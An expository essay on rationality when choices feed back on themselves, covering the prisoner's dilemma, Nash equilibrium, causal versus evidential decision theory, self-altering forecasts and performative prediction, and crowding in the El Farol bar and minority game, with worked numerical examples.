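# Defining rational choice when each choice changes the group and returns to the chooser

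## What "rational" means when other people's choices matter

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the outcome is uncertain. Game theory covers cases where the outcome depends on the choices of several agents. In both, a choice is rational if it serves the agent's own ends well, given what the agent believes. Those ends need not be selfish or admirable. A problem arises when an agent's choice changes what a group does, and the group's behavior determines how good the choice was. A standard for judging choices then has to account for the choices people make by following it.

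### Choice against nature

In the simplest case, one chooser faces a world that does not react, usually called "nature". The chooser has several possible acts, and the world may be in one of several states that the chooser does not control. Each combination of act and state leads to an outcome. An outcome's utility is a number that represents how strongly the chooser prefers it to the alternatives. To find an act's expected utility, the chooser multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability if the chooser performs the act, then adds up the results. Under the standard theory, a rational chooser picks the act with the highest expected utility.

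The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it keeps the walker dry but encumbered, with a utility of 5 in any weather. Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains, with a utility of 0, and otherwise walks dry and unencumbered, with a utility of 10. Leaving the umbrella at home therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities were instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry without it, the order of preference would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. Utilities therefore have to express how much better one outcome is than another, not just how the outcomes rank.

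Utilities are not sums of money either. An extra dollar usually matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and a person may prefer giving money away to spending it. Dollars in the examples below stand in for utilities, which assumes that the players care only about money and that every dollar counts the same.

The umbrella case is also convenient because rain is no more likely when the umbrella stays at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows what can go wrong otherwise. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass the exam, and also wasted if he is going to fail, so he had better not study. He overlooks that studying changes his chance of passing. Comparing acts state by state is safe only when the choice of act makes no difference to how likely the states are, and people disagree about what "makes no difference" should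 mean.

### A swap that goes wrong

The uncertain part of the world can also be another person. The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma, which the complex-systems researcher Fabio Boschetti describes as a swap in *Rationality, complexity and self-organisation*. Two people each own an object, and each values their own at $1 and the other's at $2. They agree to exchange the objects in boxes, but either can send an empty box. They deal with each other only once, and neither has to worry about reputation or revenge. The table shows the value of what each player ends up with, yours first.

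| | The other sends the object | The other sends an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| You send the object | $2, $2 | $0, $3 |
| You send an empty box | $3, $0 | $1, $1 |

A player's best response is the choice that gives that player the most, given what the others do. If the other person sends the object, your best response is to send an empty box, which gets you $3 instead of $2. If the other person sends an empty box, your best response is still to send an empty box, which gets you $1 instead of nothing. Cheating is thus a dominant choice, one that is better for you whatever the others do. Your best response therefore doesn't depend on how honest you think the other person is. If p is the probability that the other person sends the object, honesty has an expected value of 2p dollars and cheating has an expected value of 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, which is one dollar more for every value of p.

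The other player can reason the same way, so both cheat. Each keeps an object worth $1 to them, when both could have had $2. They will regret the pair of choices, which neither player chose. But neither will regret their own choice given the other's, because sending the object to a cheat would have left them with nothing.

Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood, two mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, first ran the game as an experiment in January 1950, according to Holt and Roth (2004) in *The Nash equilibrium*. Albert Tucker saw the payoffs on a blackboard there and later added the story about prisoners. Players in that experiment and in many later ones often managed to cooperate, at least to some degree. This is evidence against the theory as a prediction of what people do, but much weaker evidence about what they ought to do, partly because real players often care about fairness. Someone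 who minds cheating does not get three units of utility from a $3 result, and so is playing a different game.

### Equilibrium and deliberate chance

Most games have no dominant choice, and a player's best response varies with what the others do. For these games, *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) introduced the concept that game theorists still use first, the Nash equilibrium. It is a set of choices, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the rest. Holt and Roth test for an equilibrium by asking whether anyone would want to reconsider if all the players announced their choices at the same moment. In the swap, two honest players fail the test because either could go from $2 to $3 by switching. One honest player and one cheat also fail because the honest one could go from nothing to $1. Two cheats pass, as they must, because no equilibrium can contain a choice that another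 choice dominates. The test considers only what a player could gain by switching alone, so an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it.

Some games fail the announcement test whatever the players announce. In matching pennies, two people each show one side of a coin. The first wins the other's penny if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Whichever sides they show, the loser would rather have shown the other side. The way out is a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. If the second player shows heads half the time, the first player does equally well with heads, with tails, or with any mixture of the two. The same holds in reverse, so a pair of fair coin tosses is an equilibrium. (Theorists still disagree about what a mixed strategy represents. It may be a real act of randomising, or it may only express the opponents' uncertainty.)

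If players can use mixed strategies, every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium. Nash proved this using a rule for adjusting strategies. Given a mixed strategy for each player, the rule adds weight to every plain choice that would do better than that player's current mixture, in proportion to its advantage, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Small changes in the starting strategies produce only small changes in the result. A theorem of Brouwer's guarantees that such a rule has a fixed point, a set of strategies that it leaves unchanged. At a fixed point, no plain choice does better than any player's mixture, which is the condition for an equilibrium.

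Randomising doesn't help in the swap, because a player who sends the object with probability q ends up, on average, q dollars worse off than one who always cheats.

### What an act brings about and what it indicates

The calculation with p assumed that the other person is equally likely to be honest whichever box you send. Now suppose the two players are psychological twins who think alike and know it. Your choice is then excellent evidence about the other player's, even though you have no contact with them and can't influence what they choose. Decision theorists have two methods of computing an act's value, and in this case the two methods give opposite answers.

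Evidential expected value uses the probability of each state conditional on the act, so it treats the act as evidence about the state. Suppose you think there is a 90 per cent chance that your twin will do whatever you do. Given that you send the object, your twin probably sends one too, so honesty is worth 0.9 × $2 + 0.1 × $0 = $1.80. Given that you cheat, your twin probably cheats too, so cheating is worth 0.1 × $3 + 0.9 × $1 = $1.20. With these payoffs, honesty has the higher value whenever the chance of a match is above three quarters.

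Causal expected value uses the probability that a state would hold if you were to act, so it measures what the act would bring about. Putting an object in your box doesn't affect whether your twin fills theirs. The probability p that your twin is honest is therefore the same whether you cheat or not, and cheating is still worth a dollar more, whatever p is.

The two methods agree about the umbrella, since carrying one neither causes good weather nor indicates it. They also agree that the student should study, because studying both causes passing and indicates it. They can disagree only when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper described the contrast as one between an act's worth as news and its effectiveness.

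The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the causal side, arguing that a good decision aims at good results and not at signs of them. The usual objection is that people who follow this view do worse. Twins who reason causally get $1 each, while twins who reason evidentially get $2 each. Defenders of the causal view reply that some situations reward irrational people, and that each of the evidential twins would have made another dollar by cheating. Both sides are right about the money. They disagree about which probability belongs in the definition of expected utility, and until that is settled, there are two standards of rational choice for a single swap of two objects.

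### The loop, and a definition that refers to itself

When other people are also choosing, choice is circular. An agent's choice combines with everyone else's to produce a group outcome, which determines what the choice was worth. That worth, or the agent's estimate of it, is the reason for the agent's next choice. Streb (2015), in *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium*, finds two versions of this process in Nash's work. In the first, players know the structure of the game, so they can reason through the whole process and use the solution to predict one another. In the second, players do not know the structure, but they can adjust their behaviour step by step as they see the results.

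Where this cycle of responses leads depends on the game. If two people enter the swap intending to be honest, one notices that an empty box would bring $3 and changes plan. The other now stands to lose everything and also does better with an empty box, so the process stops there. In 1838, Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed a case that settles more gradually, in which two owners of mineral springs each decide how much water to sell. If the price is 12 minus their combined output and production is free, an owner's best output is half the difference between 12 and the rival's output. That is 6 against a rival who sells nothing. The rival's best response to 6 is 3, the best response to 3 is 4.5, the next is 3.75, and the outputs approach 4 for each owner. Matching pennies never settles. The loser of each round switches to the other side of the coin, which makes the other player the loser, and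 after four switches both are back where they began.

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that no method of adjustment meeting a short list of minimal requirements is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in every game. Even the adjustment Nash used to prove that an equilibrium exists can fail to reach one when applied repeatedly.

The definition of rationality is also circular. If a rational choice is the best response to what the others do, and the others are rational, then what they do depends on the same definition. The definition has to refer to its own results, somewhat as the Liar sentence refers to its own truth. Holt and Roth imagine someone who advises every player in a game. Good advice must still be good when everyone follows it, so it has to form an equilibrium. Otherwise, at least one player would do better to ignore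 it if the rest followed it. In 1950, Nash called an equilibrium "self-countering", meaning that the set of strategies is the best reply to itself. Boschetti attributes the lack of a single criterion that covers even very simple games to self-reference and to the gap between what is good for an individual and what is good for the group.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker holds that games require no new account of rationality. *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015) presents his view that other people's acts are just more facts about an uncertain world, like the weather. A player forms beliefs about them and maximises expected utility as before. This works well when the beliefs rest on something like a record of past behaviour. It also works in the swap (twins aside), where cheating is dominant and so any belief leads to the same choice. But Stalnaker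 also allows players to predict others by assuming that they are rational. The players' beliefs then depend on what "rational" means, so the definition is still circular.

A criterion of rationality is a standard for which choices count as rational, whether or not anyone can apply it, while a decision rule is a procedure that takes what an agent knows and returns a choice. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, drew a parallel distinction in ethics, arguing that a moral theory's account of what makes an act right may survive the objection that the theory is hard to use when deciding what to do. A walker who picks up the umbrella from habit meets the expected-utility criterion without computing anything. Nash's theorem guarantees that at least one combination of strategies in every finite game meets the equilibrium criterion, but it does not give the players a practical way to find one.

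Boschetti combines the criterion and the decision rule by defining rational behaviour as a set of instructions that an agent follows to achieve a purpose. Under that definition, it is a serious objection that an agent would need fairly sophisticated computation to discover what is rational in games more complicated than the swap. The objection is much weaker if rationality is only a criterion. In the swap, by contrast, the rule "Always send an empty box" is easy to follow and meets the causal criterion perfectly, yet two players who follow it end up with a dollar each.

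## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A published forecast can be as circular as a game, even when only one person is making a decision. Suppose a pollster announces that a candidate will get 60 per cent of the vote. Some voters hear this and change their plans, so the candidate's actual share depends partly on the number announced. Weather forecasters don't have this problem because their forecasts don't affect the weather.

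In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later one of the founders of game theory, concluded that this difficulty could not be overcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) summarises his argument that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach will cause economic activity that invalidates it.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a reaction can also make a forecast come true. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it, so the forecast is self-fulfilling. A traffic service that reports an empty road sends drivers onto it, so its forecast is self-defeating. Voters can react to polls in either way. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, describes a bandwagon effect, in which voters move towards the leading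 party, and an underdog effect, in which they move towards a trailing one. Researchers disagree about how strong each effect is.

### Three elections

The pollster predicts that the candidate will get a share p of the vote, and after the forecast is published the candidate gets f(p). Both shares lie between 0 and 1. The forecast is correct if f(p) = p, meaning that the candidate gets the published share even after voters react to it. Such a p is called a fixed point of f.

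Suppose the underdog effect is smooth, with f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p, so that every extra point in the forecast lowers the candidate's result by half a point. Setting 0.8 − 0.5p equal to p gives p = 0.8/1.5, or about 0.533, and no other forecast is correct. A pollster who didn't know the formula could still approach this number if the same electorate voted repeatedly and the pollster published each result as the next forecast. Starting from a forecast of 0.8, the results would be 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.55, 0.525 and 0.5375, each half as far from 0.533 as the one before and on the other side of it.

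Now suppose that voters care only about who is ahead, and that enough of them back whoever seems to be losing. The candidate gets 0.6 of the vote if the published share is below 0.5, and 0.4 otherwise. No published forecast can be correct. The closest the pollster can come is to publish exactly 0.5 and be wrong by 0.1. Even a pollster who knew f perfectly could not publish a more accurate forecast, but could publish 0.5 and privately predict the actual result of 0.4.

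With a bandwagon effect instead, the candidate might get 0.3 of the vote if the published share is below 0.5, and 0.7 otherwise. There are then two correct forecasts, 0.3 and 0.7, because publishing either one produces that result. In a two-candidate race, the candidate loses with 0.3 and wins with 0.7, so the pollster decides the election by choosing which forecast to publish. A pollster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer either.

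### What continuity guarantees

Two papers published in 1954 found that a correct forecast always exists if f is continuous, which means that its graph has no jumps. Herbert Simon's paper was about elections, and *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, was about prices.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present Simon's argument as a drawing exercise. A square has the forecast along the bottom, the outcome up the side, and a diagonal on which the two are equal. The graph of f starts on the left edge, which lies on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, which lies on or below it. If the graph is drawn without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, it must touch the diagonal, and the forecast is correct wherever it does.

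Proving that a correct forecast exists for several parties' vote shares, or for the prices of many goods, requires Brouwer's theorem, which Nash had already used to prove that equilibria exist. *Economic Networks* (2022) states the theorem for any continuous function that sends a convex, compact set into itself. Such a set, like the possible vote shares of several parties, is bounded, includes its own edge and has no dents or holes. Continuity is sufficient but not necessary, since the bandwagon election has two correct forecasts even though f jumps.

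Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public forecasts from private ones, which nobody acts on, and concluded that the major difficulties of social prediction already arise in private prediction. This answers Morgenstern's claim that accurate public forecasts are impossible, but it understates the harm that publishing a forecast can do.

*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some authors, including Henshel in 1995, think the theorem rarely applies because continuous reactions are so unlike real social life. Strictly speaking, no electorate reacts continuously, because vote shares change by at least one vote at a time, but steps that small matter little. If voters all switch at slightly different published figures, some forecast will be right to within about one vote. If many voters switch at the same figure, however, every possible forecast may be wrong by much more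 than that. Voters may well switch together if they care about which candidate is ahead.

The forecaster also has to know f. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose that f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p describes only the half of the electorate that believes the pollster, and that the other half ignores polls and gives the candidate 0.6 of its vote. The overall result is then 0.7 − 0.25p, and the correct forecast rises from 0.533 to 0.56. A pollster who overestimates their own credibility and publishes 0.533 will see a result of about 0.567. Palacio-Vera concludes that a correct forecast may exist without forecasters ever knowing it.

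Trial and error may not lead to a fixed point either. *Economic Networks* notes that Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but not that it is unique or stable. The function f(p) = 1 − p is continuous and its only fixed point is 0.5, but a pollster who starts at 0.6 and uses each result as the next forecast will swing between 0.6 and 0.4 forever. Palacio-Vera finds the same swing in a model of people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers choosing between two roads. The El Farol bar, which people want to visit only if it won't be too crowded, poses a similar problem. The swing dies away if people correct only part of their last error. A pollster who moves three quarters of the way from the last forecast to the last result goes from 0.6 to 0.45, then to 0.525, and on towards 0.5.

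When people instead do what they expect others to do, as depositors do in a bank run, Palacio-Vera's model has no settled outcome for a private forecaster to predict. A public forecast will still come true if everyone believes it. This reverses Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion, because the forecaster's main problem is now credibility.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist in a market under uncertainty unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. This holds even in an economy that is otherwise well behaved.

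### Holmes and Moriarty

Morgenstern also gave an example in which the forecaster and the person whose actions he forecasts are enemies. Sherlock Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, fleeing Professor Moriarty, who means to kill him. The train stops once, at Canterbury. Holmes has seen Moriarty at the station and expects him to hire a faster train and wait at Dover, so Holmes should get out at Canterbury. But if Moriarty foresees this, he will stop at Canterbury, and Holmes should stay on to Dover. Moriarty may foresee that too. Sakai (2021), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and Theory of Games*, quotes Morgenstern's 1935 conclusion that no act of knowledge can break this chain of guesses, and that only an arbitrary decision can, which the other man would also have to foresee.

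Suppose Holmes and Moriarty both know a forecast of where Holmes will get out. If the forecast is Dover, Moriarty goes to Dover, so Holmes gets out at Canterbury. If it is Canterbury, Moriarty goes there and Holmes continues to Dover. Either forecast makes itself false, and there are no forecasts between the two for a continuous graph to pass through.

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern filled the gap by letting Holmes and Moriarty choose at random. Carter's *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* (1988) reproduces their payoffs, which are Moriarty's gains and also Holmes's losses.

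| | Holmes goes on to Dover | Holmes gets out at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

If Holmes and Moriarty meet, Holmes dies. If Holmes reaches Dover alone, he escapes to the Continent, which is worse for Moriarty than losing him at Canterbury and still being able to chase him.

Let h be the probability that Holmes goes on to Dover. Moriarty's expected gain is 100h if he goes to Dover, and −50h + 100(1 − h), or 100 − 150h, if he stops at Canterbury. These are equal when h is 0.4. Let m be the probability that Moriarty goes to Dover. Holmes's expected loss is 150m − 50 at Dover and 100 − 100m at Canterbury, and these are equal when m is 0.6. At these values neither man can gain by changing his own probability, and the game has no other equilibrium. Moriarty gains 40 on average. The two men meet with probability 0.4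 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 48 per cent. Holmes has a 16 per cent chance of escaping abroad and a 36 per cent chance of getting away at Canterbury.

Conan Doyle had Holmes get out at Canterbury and watch Moriarty's train go past. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote in a footnote that Holmes was "as good as 48% dead" when his train left London. Carter objects that nobody can be 48 per cent dead. The figure is the probability, before the men draw lots, that Holmes will die, and Doyle's ending is one possible result of the draw. Carter's criticism of the footnote is fair, but it doesn't affect the solution.

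Randomising helps because a forecast of Holmes can now be any probability from 0 to 1, and each man's expected payoff changes smoothly with the odds. The best responses still jump, though. If the forecast of h is slightly above 0.4, Moriarty goes to Dover for certain and Holmes should get out at Canterbury, so h is 0. If it is slightly below 0.4, the same reasoning gives h = 1. At exactly 0.4, Moriarty is indifferent and can use any odds, including the 0.6 that makes Holmes indifferent too. Every value of h is then a best response. On Simon's drawing, a vertical line at 0.4 now joins the two pieces of the graph, and the diagonal crosses it.

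Nash avoided the jump by using a rule that adjusts the odds gradually. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) gives a shorter proof that every finite game has an equilibrium. The proof works because the relevant function of the players' odds is a polynomial and therefore continuous.

None of this gives Holmes a reason to use these particular odds. If Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 0.6, Holmes loses 40 on average whether he stays on the train, gets out or chooses between the two at random with any odds. Holmes's 0.4 is meant to keep Moriarty indifferent, but Holmes has no reason to do that once he takes Moriarty's odds as given.

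In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a cautious player has a reason to use the equilibrium odds. By using 0.4, Holmes limits his average loss to 40 even if Moriarty discovers his odds. If Holmes used even odds and Moriarty found out, Moriarty would go to Dover and gain 50 on average. This reason applies if Holmes fears discovery, but not if he is sure that Moriarty's odds are 0.6. Equilibrium odds also do not generally give this protection when the players' interests partly coincide.

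Alternatively, the 0.4 might describe Moriarty's uncertainty rather than anything Holmes does. It is then the only forecast of Holmes that doesn't provoke a reaction that makes it wrong, but it no longer helps Holmes decide where to get out. Sakai finds it unbelievable that either man would draw lots in a duel that happens only once, and prefers Doyle's decisive Holmes. That may be right as psychology, but it doesn't stop the regress, because Moriarty could foresee a decisive choice too, unless his ability to compute what Holmes will do is limited.

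### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning, where a statistical model makes separate predictions about many people. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. Suppose a bank's model rates a loan applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual practice is to refit the model when new data show that its predictions have become inaccurate, but the refitted model then changes the data again.

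Let θ stand for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that arise once the model is in use. A loss function measures how bad a prediction is, for example by squaring the error. A model is stable if no other model would have a lower average loss on D(θ), the data that arise from using the first model. It is optimal if no other model would have a lower average loss when each is measured on the data its own use would produce. In both cases the model's user wants a low loss. The test for stability holds the data fixed, much as each player in a Nash equilibrium takes the other players' choices as given, while the test for optimality allows for people's reactions to a change of model.

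A model is stable if refitting it to the data produced under its use gives the same model again. A bank can test for stability with the data it has, but to test for optimality it would need to know how people would react to models it has never used. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that refitting converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, γ is a lower limit on the curvature of the loss at every setting of the model, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each refit multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks towards zero when that number is below 1. For a single published number and a squared error, γ and β are equal, so the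 condition requires the steepness of f to be below 1. The smooth underdog election meets this condition with a steepness of 0.5, but the rule f(p) = 1 − p has a steepness of exactly 1, which is why its forecasts swing for ever.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states that refitting is not guaranteed to converge if the loss lacks the required curvature or smoothness, or if people react too strongly. Curvature matters even when the reaction is weak. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the loss is a straight-line function of θ, and refitting makes θ jump between −1 and 1 forever, although the model with θ = 0 is stable.

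*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proved that reusing data from earlier rounds can widen the range of cases in which refitting converges. In the swinging election, for example, if each new forecast is the average of the last two results, the forecasts 0.6 and 0.4 are followed by 0.5, 0.55, 0.475 and 0.4875, and converge to 0.5.

However, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proved that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Computer scientists think it unlikely that any efficient method exists for finding such an equilibrium. This result supports the old worry that a correct forecast might exist but be impossible to find in practice, even with better methods.

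Even a stable model that is easy to find may not be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, which can represent any event that happens to some people and not others. A model gives the event a probability of 0.5 + θ in one group and 0.5 − θ in another. The true probabilities are 0.5 + μ + εθ and 0.5 − μ − εθ, where μ is the difference from 0.5 without any reaction to the model and ε is the strength of that reaction. Under squared error, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

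Let μ and ε both be 0.2. The stable model predicts 75 per cent for the first group, and the actual rate is 75 per cent. Its average squared error is 0.1875, since even a correct probability leaves individual cases uncertain. The optimal model predicts about 83 per cent for the same group, and the actual rate is about 77 per cent, yet its average squared error is only about 0.1833. The exaggerated prediction moves the rate further from 50 per cent, which makes individual cases easier to predict and lowers the error by more than the inaccuracy raises it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing the loss by changing the outcomes "steering", as opposed to "learning".

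Perdomo and colleagues also proved, under some conditions on the loss, that the gap between stable and optimal models is small when the reaction is weak. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proved that with stronger reactions the only stable model can be the worst one available, even where refitting converges to it. The coin example shows this when μ is 0, ε is 0.6, and θ can range from −0.5 to 0.5. Each refit multiplies θ by 0.6, so the model ends up predicting 50 per cent for everyone. That prediction is correct, but its average squared error is 0.25, which is higher than that of every other model. The lowest error, 0.2, belongs to models that predict the event with certainty in one group and rule it out in the other, although the true probabilities are then 80 and 20 per cent.

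The same split appears when a forecaster's pay depends on a scoring rule, a formula that pays most for honest forecasts as long as they don't influence the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that when forecasts do influence the outcome, repeated refitting leads to fixed points, where the forecast comes true once made, while maximising the score leads to different reports. The rational forecast may then be the one that comes true or the one that scores best, depending on the forecaster's goal.

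Forecasters may also see only some of the reactions to their forecasts. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app that affects both its existing users and people who might join. In the worst case, the people in the sample behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the model fits the data but is wrong about almost everyone. They find a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

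Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, nevertheless proved that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however people react. This accuracy has to be statistical, because no single forecast is correct in the election where voters back the apparent loser. A pollster in that election could choose at random, with even odds, between publishing 0.5 and a figure just below it. The result would be 0.4 half the time and 0.6 the other half, so the forecasts would be right on average, though each would be off by about 0.1.

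Perdomo also shows that accurate predictions of this kind are often undesirable. Suppose that 10 per cent of a bank's borrowers default if it predicts 10 per cent and charges them little, and that 30 per cent default if it predicts 30 per cent and charges them more. Both predictions are accurate and stable. If the bank starts with the higher one, its records will not show that two thirds of the defaults were avoidable.

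## Crowding: when a rule fails because everyone follows it

A forecast can become wrong because people act on it, even if nobody publishes it. When many people privately predict the same event from the same records by the same method, they reach the same number and react to it together, as they would to an announcement. This does harm when people would rather avoid one another, like drivers choosing a road or diners choosing a small restaurant.

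### The El Farol bar

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, based his example on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that offered Irish music on Thursday nights. In his version, 100 people decide each week, without consulting one another, whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 people come, and otherwise it is better to stay at home. Each person knows only how many people came in earlier weeks, so they try to predict the attendance and go if their prediction is below 60.

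Suppose the last five attendances were 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. Someone who expects the same number as last week predicts 35 and goes. Someone who thinks there is a five-week cycle predicts 76 and stays at home. Another person thinks attendance swings from one side of 50 to the other, predicts 65, and also stays at home. All three predictions are defensible, and which one is right depends on how the other 99 people are forecasting. Arthur concluded that the problem has no deductive solution, because nobody can reason from the facts to the correct way of forecasting.

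Agreeing on a forecasting method would make things worse, because any forecast that everyone shares turns out wrong, as in the election where voters back the apparent loser. If everyone expects fewer than 60 people, all 100 go, and if everyone expects a crowd, nobody goes.

### Why a shared rule fails

In 1997, Challet and Zhang reduced the bar problem to what is now called the minority game in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. In each round, an odd number of players simultaneously choose one of two sides, and everyone on the less crowded side wins. This version makes it easy to give a general proof of Arthur's point about shared forecasts.

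Suppose all N players have the same information, I, and use the same deterministic rule, f, to choose a side. Each player then chooses the same side, f(I), so they are all in the majority and all lose. They will lose the next round too, because they have all seen the same result and will apply the same rule to it.

The proof holds for any f, so a cleverer rule fails in the same way. A player may reason that everyone is about to go left, so going right is best. If the shared rule includes that reasoning, everyone goes right, and with one more step of reasoning everyone goes left again.

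Holt and Roth's adviser, whose advice has to be good even when everyone follows it, therefore can't give all the players the same definite instruction. The adviser could number 101 players and tell the first 50 to go left and the rest to go right. That is still one deterministic rule, but each player now has different information, since each knows a different number. Players can also avoid crowding by tossing coins or by following different rules, as the people in Arthur's simulation do.

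### Arthur's simulation

Arthur wrote several dozen predictors, each a formula that turns past attendances into a forecast. He made many copies and distributed them at random among 100 simulated agents, giving each agent, say, 6, 12 or 23. Every week, each agent acts on whichever of its predictors has been most accurate so far, then learns the attendance and updates its predictors' records. Once the agents have their predictors and a starting history, the simulation is deterministic.

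Attendance fluctuated, but its average always converged to 60. Regular cycles didn't last, because agents who detected a cycle acted on it, which destroyed it. On average, about 40 per cent of the predictors in use forecast attendance above 60 and about 60 per cent forecast attendance below 60. This split persisted even though the predictors on each side kept changing. Arthur compares it to a forest that keeps its outline as individual trees come and go. He found the same pattern with different types of predictor and different numbers of them per agent.

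He argues that the split corrects itself. If 70 per cent of the predictors in use gave high forecasts for a while, only about 30 people would come. Predictors that forecast about 30 would then have the best records, more agents would act on them, and attendance would rise. This requires some variety among the agents' predictors. If every predictor always gave a number below 60, all 100 agents would go every week.

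Game theory offers another explanation. Arthur notes that if we treat the bar problem as a pure game of prediction, forecasting attendance above 60 with probability 0.4 and below 60 with probability 0.6 is a Nash equilibrium. The economist Eduardo Zambrano later worked out the mixed equilibria of the bar game and showed that the agents' way of learning makes attendance vary much as it would in those equilibria. This is why a fully deterministic simulation looks random.

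Suppose a pleasant evening at the bar is worth 1, a crowded one −1 and a night at home 0, and everyone goes with the same probability. Each person is indifferent between going and staying home when the bar is as likely to be crowded as not, which happens when the shared probability of going is slightly below 0.6. Attendance then averages just under 60, with a standard deviation (roughly, its typical distance from the average) of about 5.

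In such an equilibrium, people are indifferent between going to the bar and staying at home, so on average they gain nothing from the bar. Equilibria in which the same 59 people go every week are better. None of the 59 wants to stay at home, and none of the other 41 can gain by joining them, because a sixtieth person would make the bar crowded. But there are about 2 × 10²⁸ ways to choose the 59, and the attendance record doesn't help people choose among them.

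An average of 60 is therefore weak evidence that the agents have solved the problem. A bar that is half empty with 30 people one week and packed with 90 the next also averages 60. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) cites a recent proof that attendance can become chaotic if people learn fast and cannot communicate. The average still matches the equilibrium, but the results for the group are poor.

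### The minority game against a row of coins

The minority game makes this waste easy to measure. With 101 players, at most 50 can win a round. If all of them toss fair coins, the number on a given side has a standard deviation of about 5 (half the square root of 101), and the minority averages about 46.5. *Maximise Global Gain in the Minority Game* (Liaw, 2008) gives a general formula of 0.5 − 0.4/√N points per player per round, or about 0.46 when N is 101. A player wins less than half the time because joining a side makes it larger. If the other 100 split evenly, whichever side the player joins becomes the majority.

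If every player tosses a fair coin, the result is a mixed equilibrium, because each player faces 100 other coin-tossers and has the same 46 per cent chance of winning on either side. Any fixed split of 50 and 51 is also an equilibrium, because a loser who switched sides would make the other side the majority and still lose.

Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, tested whether simulated players who learn from experience can do better than coin flips. The two sides are labeled 0 and 1. All the players know which side won each of the last m rounds, where m is their memory. Each player holds two strategies. A strategy is a table that lists every possible sequence of m winners and the side to join after each one. The table has 2ᵐ rows, so with a memory of 2 it has four, for the sequences 00, 01, 10 and 11.

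The researchers filled the tables at random, and players kept the same two for the whole game. In each round, a table earns a point if the side it names wins, whether or not the player used it. The player follows the table with more points and tosses a coin if they are tied. For each value of m, the researchers ran 32 games of 10,000 rounds with 101 players, dealing new tables for each game. They measured the standard deviation of the number of players on side 1. A small standard deviation means that most rounds split almost evenly and so had many winners.

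With short memories, the standard deviation was far above the coin-tossers' 5 and varied widely from run to run. It fell below 5 when the memory length, m, was 5, and of the whole-number values it was lowest when m was 6. With longer memories it rose slowly back towards 5. In *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games*, Manuca, Li and colleagues tested values of m between whole numbers by merging some rows of the tables, and found the minimum at an m between 5.2 and 5.7.

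The best memory length depends on the size of the group. *Minority Games* (Yeung and Zhang, 2008) reports that when players have two tables each, results are best at a ratio of about 0.34 table rows per player, or roughly 34 rows for 101 players and 340 for 1,001. In groups with too few rows per player, the standard deviation grows in proportion to N, whereas for coin-tossers it grows only as the square root of N. Adding players therefore makes coin-tossing less wasteful per head, but it doesn't help a group with short memories.

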